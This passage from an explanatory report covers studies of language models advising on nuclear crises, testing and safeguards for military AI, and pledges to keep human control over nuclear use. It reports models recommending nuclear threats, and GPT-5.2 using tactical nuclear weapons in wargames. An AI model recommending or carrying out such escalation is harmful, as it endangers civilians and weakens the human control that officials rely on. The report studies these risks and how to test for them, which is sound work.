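Jensen and colleagues used separate questions instead of a continuing game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. They put each prompt to eight models five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

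In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of ERNIE 4.5's answers, the lowest share of any model, and 23% of GLM-4.7's, the highest. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

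Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers. These figures are compatible because each game gave it many turns in which a single nuclear use would count, against an opponent that might also be escalating, while each benchmark answer was a single choice with no consequences. Neither percentage measures how aggressive the model is in general.

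The models often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a prompt. The next table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt were the same and how often some chose nuclear options and others non-nuclear ones.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
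| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Some of this variation comes from the method. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows a model's answers to vary. Officials could reduce the variation with a stricter setting, but a model that always gives the same answer may still give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

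An official who asks a model a question only once cannot see how its answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, and five officials each ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one will receive a nuclear recommendation. An official who receives one may not know that others received different advice.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of the difference may reflect the countries' policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The benchmark has no correct answer for each country, so its results cannot separate knowledge of policy from bias.

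Wording had a smaller effect, which varied between models. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

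### From a model's advice to an official's decision

Neither study tested how officials respond to a model's advice. Payne's models acted as the leaders, and the benchmark ended with the model's recommendation. Officials might reject advice to make a nuclear threat because they fear the consequences, have information the model lacks or have to answer to colleagues and voters. They might also accept it too readily under pressure. The experiments on automation bias showed that people can rely on a machine's advice too little or too much.

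The studies also lack a human comparison. Experts answering the benchmark's questions might choose nuclear threats more or less often than the models, and might disagree among themselves just as much. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but their scenario had no nuclear options. A direct test would give groups of officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and compare their decisions.

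A system in government use would probably also behave differently from the models in these experiments, because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools. It might not be limited to five fixed options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, the models' alternatives mostly combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

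Advice could still influence a decision even if officials don't follow it. If a model drafts three courses of action for a president and one is a nuclear threat, that threat becomes one of the options under discussion. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests such threats could make them seem more normal. This is plausible, given how often the models chose threats, but nobody has yet measured the effect on officials.

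### Whether using AI changes the nuclear threshold

The Atlantic Council worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist to examine whether an attack that uses AI makes a nuclear response more likely. At a workshop in Washington, participants considered a hypothetical attack by a large number of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

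The Atlantic Council concluded that the nuclear threshold depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, and that using AI does not in itself raise or lower it. It also warned that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error and misperception, so AI could still indirectly contribute to escalation.

The finding rests on workshop participants' judgements about a drone attack, so it cannot show how a government would react if it believed an opponent had used AI to locate its nuclear launchers. If the choice of target matters most, a threat to those launchers could lower the threshold whether AI or a human analyst had found them.

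## Testing, safeguards and human control

A military has to decide well before a crisis whether a model is good enough to use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that no binding standard governs how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. Existing certification procedures were written for conventional weapons, which behave more predictably. A learned model can do well in one region and badly in another, so testers have to try it under varied conditions.

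### A sequence of tests

Testing can start with places and seasons missing from the training data. Testers should hold back whole regions instead of splitting the images at random. This shows whether the model recognises launchers or only familiar ground. It does not show how the model would perform in an opponent's territory, where testers cannot place a launcher and photograph it.

A region held back for testing also becomes less useful as a test the more developers use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained on many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. If developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Testers can guard against this by keeping one region secret from the developers until the end.

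Engineers can then test the software on unfamiliar sensor angles. By measuring accuracy at growing distances from the nearest training angle, they can set a limit beyond which the software should not name a vehicle. But an aircraft may approach a new region from a new angle, so tests also need to cover combinations of conditions. Five regions, four seasons and four angles make 80 combinations, and testing 100 launchers in each would take 8,000 images. Even then, if a model found 90 of the 100 launchers in one combination, its true detection probability there could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

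Testers then switch off data feeds, delay them or replace them with old data. The combined system should do at least as well as the remaining sensors would alone, a test that the fusion network CFT would have failed badly. Ten feeds can fail in 1,023 combinations, and the 179 sources in Central Command's version of Maven form 15,931 pairs, so testers can't try every combination. They will naturally choose the most likely failures and could miss the more damaging ones that an attacker would choose.

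In the next stage, a red team hides vehicles, plants decoys and jams links. It should see the result of each attempt and try again, as a real opponent would. The time and money it needs to deceive the model are more informative than a pass or fail result. A model that withstands the red team has been tested only against the tricks that this team knew and had the resources to try.

The final stage is to test the model with the people who will use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Half of the crews could handle one scenario with the software and half without it, then swap for a second scenario. This would show whether the software improves decisions, which scores on image tests cannot measure. These exercises cannot show how a crew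 would behave if it believed that missiles were really coming. Crews also learn to expect an attack if every exercise contains one, although a real warning crew may never see one.

### Running a new model beside the old one

A model that passes these tests can run in parallel with the existing system. It receives the same live data and records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Operators should not see the answers, because seeing them might influence the decisions that testers want to compare with the model's.

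Running the old and new systems in parallel saves work because investigators learn most from the events on which the two disagree. Suppose the systems disagree about 30 suspicious events in a year, and investigators find that the new one was right about 20 of them. If the systems were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 5% of the time. A three-month trial might produce only seven disagreements. If the new system were right about five of those, luck would be a much more plausible explanation, because it would do at least that well 23% of the time even if the systems were equally good.

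Testers also have to check some cases in which both systems agree, since both may be wrong. In missile warning, parallel running can measure false alarms but not missed attacks. Even a year without a false alarm would show only, by the rule of three, that the true rate is probably below about three a year (at 95% confidence). Parallel running also doesn't show how far operators will trust the model once it has authority.

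Every update needs new tests, and a better average score is not enough. A version that gets 920 of 1,000 test cases right instead of 900 may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 new ones. If all 40 are failures to detect the same type of launcher, an adversary could use that type to avoid detection. Using the same test repeatedly also raises the chance that a worthless update will pass by luck. If each of 20 such updates has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

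Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of drift, in which a model's performance worsens after deployment. Seasons, sensors and the opponent's equipment change, so a force has to repeat some tests even when the software stays the same.

Running each new version of the FORGE missile-warning software in parallel for three months would delay its release to crews by that long. An urgent repair would have to wait or skip the trial. Keeping the previous version ready to use would at least let a crew go back to it if the repair made things worse.

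### Safeguards in the design

Testing will not find every fault, so engineers also need to limit the harm a fault can do. The drawbacks in the table are inferred from how each safeguard works, not measured.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processing paths | One fault corrupts every report | Two sets of software, data and links to maintain |
| Raw evidence on the screen | A wrong label or summary looks certain | Reading time, and training in how to interpret sensor data |
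| Data-age warnings | An old record looks current | Dating every entry, and many harmless warnings |
| Refusal on unfamiliar input | The model puts an unknown object into a known class | More cases for people to judge |
| Non-AI fallback | The model, its supplier or its data link fails | Older equipment to maintain, and regular practice |
| Extra decision time | People approve a report without checking it | A target may escape, or an attack may destroy weapons before they are used |

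Two processing paths help only if they stay separate until an officer compares their results. In 1980 a failed chip changed messages after they had left the sensors, so two programs reading those messages would both have reported missiles. Raw sensor data would have exposed the fault, because the sensor stations had detected nothing. Raw data gives less protection against a good decoy, which may look as convincing in the original image as in the software's output.

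A warning about old data should use the date of the newest observation behind an entry rather than the date of its last review. Staff reviewed the school in Minab several times without correcting its entry, so a warning based on the last review would not have flagged the record as old.

Analysts have to review the detections a model refuses to classify, and there are most of these when analysts are busiest. If a model processes 1,000 detections an hour and refuses 2% of them in peacetime, analysts receive 20 cases an hour. In the first days of a war, smoke, jamming and unfamiliar equipment might raise the share to 30%, or 300 cases an hour. Commanders would then be tempted to make the model answer more often, even though its answers would be least reliable under those conditions.

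A fallback also loses value if crews don't practise with it. Practising without the AI one day a month would take about 5% of a crew's working time. Maven's users may no longer have an older system to practise on.

Taking extra time to check a target is less of a problem when it is a building than when it is a vehicle. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres per hour moves almost seven kilometres during a ten-minute check. In a nuclear crisis, a state that plans to retaliate only after an attack has far more time for checks, but it risks losing its land-based missiles.

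### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for ‘smooth transition’* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. These meeting summaries are politically important, but they create no legal duty and provide for no inspections.

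A year later, China returned to broader wording. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 called for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, as Saalman notes. This phrase could cover conventional weapons too, but China can decide which systems are relevant, and it has not made clear what it means by human control.

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons. The text appears as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

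A statute carries more weight than a meeting summary, but this one contains no specific ban, required test or penalty. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" human control, which is stronger than the statute's "should not". A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

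*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists Britain, China, France and the United States, but not Russia, as having made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. Governments can change such policies unilaterally. India told a United Nations forum in 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential in the use of autonomous weapons, but its envoys refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. Sixty-three countries have backed the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, a declaration that emphasises human control over nuclear use, but neither India nor China has endorsed it.

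### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American summary announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

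Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control. The wording Bessent described is also weak, because an officer who pressed a button to confirm a machine's choice would count as "involved".

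The incident channel could be more practical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

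A bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The dialogue and channel include no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a comparison with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show what a neural network will do. Even if inspectors saw a launch button for a human operator, a later software update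 could bypass it.

### What a launch pledge leaves out

A country could keep its promise of human control over nuclear use and still launch an attack because of a software error. For example, a warning model might misidentify sunlit clouds as five missiles, and a language model might summarise the detections as a probable attack. If the president read the summary and ordered a launch, the country would have kept its promise because a person made the decision.

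A pledge that a human will make the final decision can even be compatible with Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion, then checked for a communications link to the Soviet leaders. If it found none, it passed launch authority to an official in a bunker. That official would still have made the decision, but on the basis of an automatic judgement that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead.

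The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review comes closer to covering the data. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include missile warning. General Anthony Cotton repeated the promise to Congress in March 2025, but the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review that year, which makes current policy harder to judge.

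It is also unclear what the promise requires of a program that discards most detections before anyone sees them. Officers who review only the remaining alarms can reject a false one but cannot catch a real launch that the program has discarded. Congress did not exclude AI from early warning. The 2025 defence act describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, and Encode reads the act as allowing this use.

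Conventional weapons fall under a looser standard than nuclear ones. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not human control. Saalman warns that this difference may complicate rules for platforms that can carry either kind of weapon. The directive may soon change. Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

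### A proposed framework for assessing risk

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal covers the software and its operators as well as the launch decision. US Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, would write common guidance with the research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains American warheads. Assessors would measure how often a model invents information, how much its operators depend on it and how well it withstands known attacks. Systems whose failure could affect escalation would face stricter oversight than others, such as models of ageing warheads.

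Under a proposal by a fellow in a six-month policy programme, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would apply the guidance. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for the nuclear arsenal. The proposal is not government policy.

The proposal would give the AI office a leading part in judging the risks of military AI. One objection is that the office is not independent, because it also promotes the technology and took over responsibility for Maven in 2026. The proposal also sets no error rate at which a system would fail the assessment and gives nobody a veto, so a system could be deployed even if an assessment found serious faults.

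The choice of risks is also open to criticism. Invented information is mainly a problem with language models, whereas the AI already used in early-warning sensors is simpler. If a filter discards a real missile plume, a measure of invented information would not count the error, so assessors would need to measure missed launches separately.

Supporters of faster adoption could object that months of assessment might delay software that prevents false alarms. The same wish for speed appears in the House defence bill, which would also create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The objection is strongest when the existing system has a known fault that the new software corrects. It is weaker for a language model that advises leaders, because a delay leaves them no worse off than they are now.

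### Automation as a nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a leader might want to give up human control. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a computer programmed to launch would do so despite the threat of retaliation.

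The researchers tested this idea on members of the British public and Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had done so. In one version President Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

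| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

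The 2023 wording explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later experiments because a real system might include a human override.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise their results as showing that automated threats are more credible and make people more willing to back down. The politicians' answers support only the second claim. Politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer that nobody could negotiate with. Backing down may also have seemed easier to justify to voters.

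Participants knew the system was switched on because, in the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed it. A real leader would have to convince an opponent that it was on, even though outsiders cannot easily inspect the software. If the opponent suspected a bluff, the advantage would shrink.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own "dead hand," an automated system to guarantee retaliation, because new weapons leave leaders less time to respond to a first strike. Submarines that can survive the strike offer another way to retaliate, without giving a computer authority to launch.

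The main reply to both arguments is that the system could launch by mistake. A warning system that averages one false alarm a year has about an 8% chance of raising at least one during a 30-day crisis. If every alarm triggered a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear attack in that period would also be about 8%. The system in the experiment would be even more dangerous, because it would have to distinguish an attack from all the other flights NATO aircraft make near a war.

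Bad data and hacking add to the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. In wargames run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so.

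Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. They also found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the British public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend money on defence. Automating a threat might improve a leader's chance of winning one confrontation, but an accidental launch could start the nuclear war that the threat was meant to avoid. A human override would make an accident less likely, but it would also let the leader back down, so the opponent would have less reason to believe the threat.
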